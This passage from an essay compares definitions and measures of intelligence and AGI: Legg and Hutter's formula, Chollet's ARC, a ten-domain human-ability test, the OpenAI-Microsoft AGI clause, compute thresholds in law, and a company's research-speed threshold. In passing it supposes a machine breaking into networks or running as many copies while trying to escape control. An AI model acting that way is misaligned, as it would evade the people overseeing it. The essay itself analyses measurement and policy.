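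The formula is short and exact, and it applies to systems that are nothing like people. But it is much less useful for judging which of two real systems is more intelligent.

### Chollet's efficiency of learning

The engineer François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill is the wrong thing to measure, because developers can buy it. With enough training data or enough built-in rules, they can make a machine excellent at almost any chosen task, and its excellence then tells us about the developers' efforts. Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In simplified form, a system's score for a task is:

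(skill reached × difficulty of generalizing) / (prior knowledge + experience)

Generalizing is difficult when the task differs greatly from anything the system has practiced. Intelligence is the average of these scores over a chosen range of tasks. Suppose two systems reach the same skill at the same task, generalizing equally far, and each starts with 10 units of relevant knowledge. One needs 10 units of experience and the other needs 990. Adding knowledge and experience gives denominators of 20 and 1,000, so the first system scores 50 times as high.

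Chollet's full formula also measures knowledge and experience by the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can compute it exactly either. As a practical substitute, he made a set of puzzles called ARC. Each one shows a few pairs of colored grids, and you have to work out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other. The puzzles require only knowledge that Chollet thinks nearly everyone has from early childhood, such as counting and the idea of an object. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are somewhat skeptical of ARC and think that in practice it became one more benchmark on which developers chase top scores, encouraged by the media.

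Chollet's definition is useful for judging how a system will cope with situations that nobody prepared it for. It is less useful for the risk argument, because a machine that learned very inefficiently, needing a trillion words of text to learn how to break into computer networks, can still break into them.

### Ten human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of ...". To make this measurable, it uses Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of mental abilities that psychologists developed from a century of factor analysis of test scores. The paper adapts the theory's broad abilities into ten domains, each worth 10 percent of the total score, and tests machines on tasks like those that psychologists give to people. One common-sense question is whether making a sandwich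 takes longer than baking bread.

They published scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5, both of which newer models have since overtaken:

| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
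| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

This is far more informative than calling GPT-5 "more intelligent". It shows, for example, that neither model could keep learning from new experiences. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) also credits the definition with taking its list of domains from an existing theory, so that a company can't quietly drop the ones where its system does badly. But the paper notes that the definition leaves unclear whether a system passes if it shows an ability only when prompted.

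The totals depend on how you combine the domain scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that a plain average lets excellence in one domain hide a complete lack of ability in another. You could instead use the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root. But both models would then get zero, because both have a zero for storing memories, and the totals would no longer show any of the progress between them.

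GPT-5 scores higher than GPT-4 in seven domains and the same in the other three, so it ranks higher under any weighting that gives those seven some weight. Ranking the two models therefore doesn't require the totals, which matter only for saying how far each model is from 100 percent.

The totals are also a doubtful basis for a forecast. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, so the total rose by 30 points in 29 months. At that rate it would reach 100 percent in early 2029. But a total of 100 percent requires full marks for storing memories, and both models scored zero there, so that score shows no upward trend to extend. Anyone who uses the total to predict when AGI will arrive has to explain which domains will improve and why.

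The definition has two further limits as a guide to danger. First, it stops at the human level. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, so a later model that proves theorems no mathematician could prove can't score higher there. Hendrycks and colleagues intend this, since they set out to define human-level AI. Second, psychologists found these abilities by studying how people differ from one another. No person can run as a thousand copies at once, so no test of human abilities covers that, though it might matter a great deal if a machine were trying to escape control.

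### Three systems in a different order each time

The proposals measure different things, so which system counts as the most intelligent can depend on the proposal used. One hypothetical system is a chess engine that plays perfectly. Its programmers have also stored in it the best response to every situation in a great many very simple games, enough to account for most of the weight in Legg and Hutter's formula. A second system has memorized a large library. It can answer questions about any book, write well and do standard math problems, but it can't learn anything new and moves at random in unfamiliar games. A third system starts with no language and almost no knowledge, but it learns fast and masters most simple games in about 20 rounds.

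| | Legg–Hutter score | Efficiency of learning | Ten human domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | 1st | joint last | 3rd |
| Memorized library | 3rd | joint last | 1st |
| Fast learner | 2nd | 1st | 2nd |

The chess engine wins on Legg and Hutter's measure because it earns rewards from the first round, while the fast learner loses points as it learns. Chollet would give the engine no credit for the stored responses, because the programmers worked them out. On the ten human domains, the library gets close to 30 percent from knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics alone. The fast learner picks up a few points for reasoning and memory, but can't take the many tests that use words. The engine gets almost nothing, since none of the domains is chess.

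Everyone in this example could agree about what each system can do and differ only in which explication they choose. The right choice depends on what they want to know. None of the three rankings shows which system might break into a bank's network, so a security team would have to test that ability directly.

### A contract that depended on AGI

Companies and governments have had to make decisions that depend on how capable an AI system is. In a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft, a lot of money depended on a loose concept, AGI. From 2019, Microsoft had rights to OpenAI's technology that would end once OpenAI achieved AGI, which the contract defined as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (techyes, 2026) reports that this wording became public in 2026 as an exhibit in a court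 case between Elon Musk and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman.

OpenAI's definition of AGI doesn't specify how to count economically valuable work, or what fraction of humans a system has to outperform. This gave whoever applied it a lot of power. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and that Microsoft reportedly worried OpenAI would make that decision too early.

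*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) lists in order the several substitutes the companies tried. Under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could earn the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Profit is far easier to check than a claim about intelligence, but the two are very different, because a modest product can make a fortune and a highly intelligent machine could do great harm before it earned anything.

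OpenAI (2025) then announced in October that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* noted that the companies hadn't disclosed the panel's criteria or members. Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term" two months earlier. Experts can settle a dispute without a definition, as judges often do, but nobody could predict the panel's decision.

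In April 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft replaced the AGI condition in their agreement with fixed dates. OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and that Microsoft's license would run through 2032. The announcement doesn't mention AGI, but Willison concludes that the AGI clause is gone, and heise's *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen their billion-dollar partnership* also reports its removal. Fixed dates work very well for two companies dividing up money, but they wouldn't help anyone decide whether a system is safe.

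### Calling for a ban and enforcing one

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangers from AI, published the Statement on Superintelligence. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. It describes superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks.

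That is precise enough for people to know what they are signing. Someone can oppose building such a machine without knowing exactly which tasks are "essentially all", just as someone can oppose a skyscraper next door without knowing how many floors make a skyscraper. To enforce a ban, though, officials would have to tell a company to stop before it had built the forbidden system, so they would need something they could measure in advance. Even an exact definition wouldn't give them that if it could only be tested on a finished machine.

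Lawmakers have mostly chosen training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that a computer performs to train a model. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's law on frontier AI, from 2025, uses 10²⁶. Engineers can estimate the figure before training starts, at roughly six operations for every parameter and every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, that gives:

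6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵

This model would be above the European threshold and below the Californian one. Neither legislature had to define intelligence, and two engineers who disagree about what intelligence is would calculate the same number for the model.

Compute is an imperfect measure of ability because the link between the two keeps changing. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two thirds each year, then after a little over two years a developer needs only a tenth as much. A model just under the threshold would then be as capable as an earlier model trained with ten times as much compute. Training compute also leaves out the computation that a reasoning model uses when it answers. The European law partly allows for this by letting officials add a model below the threshold and letting a developer argue that a model above it isn't dangerous.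 So the threshold helps people choose which models to examine more closely, but they still have to judge the danger by other means.

### A threshold for the pace of research

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold that is closer to the risk argument, because it concerns how much AI speeds up AI research. The company meets the threshold if it either observes or expects the speed-up. In an amended securities filing of November 10, 2026, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

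The threshold replaces "intelligence" with the pace of research, much as Chalmers replaced it with a self-amplifying ability. This is a good choice because an intelligence explosion would show up there first. It also lets the company act before the danger arrives, which a threshold based only on finished models would not.

But the rate is hard to estimate precisely, as the wide range around METR's estimate shows. The part of the threshold about expectations relies on the company's forecast about itself. It is reassuring that the company was willing to say it had crossed its own threshold. But a company that wanted to avoid the consequences could have made a more cautious forecast from the same data, and outsiders would have had trouble showing that it was wrong. They would have needed an exact rule for measuring progress and access to the evidence, and a more exact definition of intelligence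 wouldn't have helped them.

### Who gets to choose

*Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) argues that nobody can define intelligence without making value judgments. The paper calls intelligence a thick concept, meaning that it both describes and evaluates, as "healthy" does. Someone who calls behavior intelligent is partly saying that it is good of its kind.

Proposed definitions and tests of AGI emphasize different abilities. OpenAI defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work, which treats other work as less important. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed that a machine should be able to walk into an average American home and make coffee. DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman and the writer Michael Bhaskar suggested testing whether an AI could turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. An AI that excelled at investing might be unable to make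 coffee. Whichever test people adopt will influence what engineers try to build.

The more technical proposals also depend on values. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence as a value-dependent definition presented as purely technical. Somebody has to choose the formula's reference machine, and that choice can put almost any agent near the top. Chollet has to choose which tasks to count. Hendrycks and colleagues give music and speech the same weight as mathematics. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), they also leave out six physical or sensory abilities in the psychologists' classification, including touch and smell. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that they want to measure the mind and not its sensors or limbs. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would reply that ranking the mental above the physical is a value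 judgment.

Even with a loose definition, someone has to decide how much each kind of work counts. That decision falls to whoever is in a position to apply the word, and they don't have to explain their reasons. When OpenAI alone could declare AGI, its board could have settled a question worth billions of dollars without telling anyone how it had weighed different kinds of work. A published set of weights is just as much a value judgment, but other people can see it and argue for different ones.

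Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that researchers drop AGI as a goal, state several specific goals instead, and involve more kinds of people in choosing them. They don't call for everyone to adopt one official definition. For the risk argument, this means setting a separate threshold for each danger. Values would then affect the measurements less, though they would still affect the thresholds. For example, people with opposite politics can agree on whether a machine broke into a test network and still disagree about how often it has to succeed before the government should step in.
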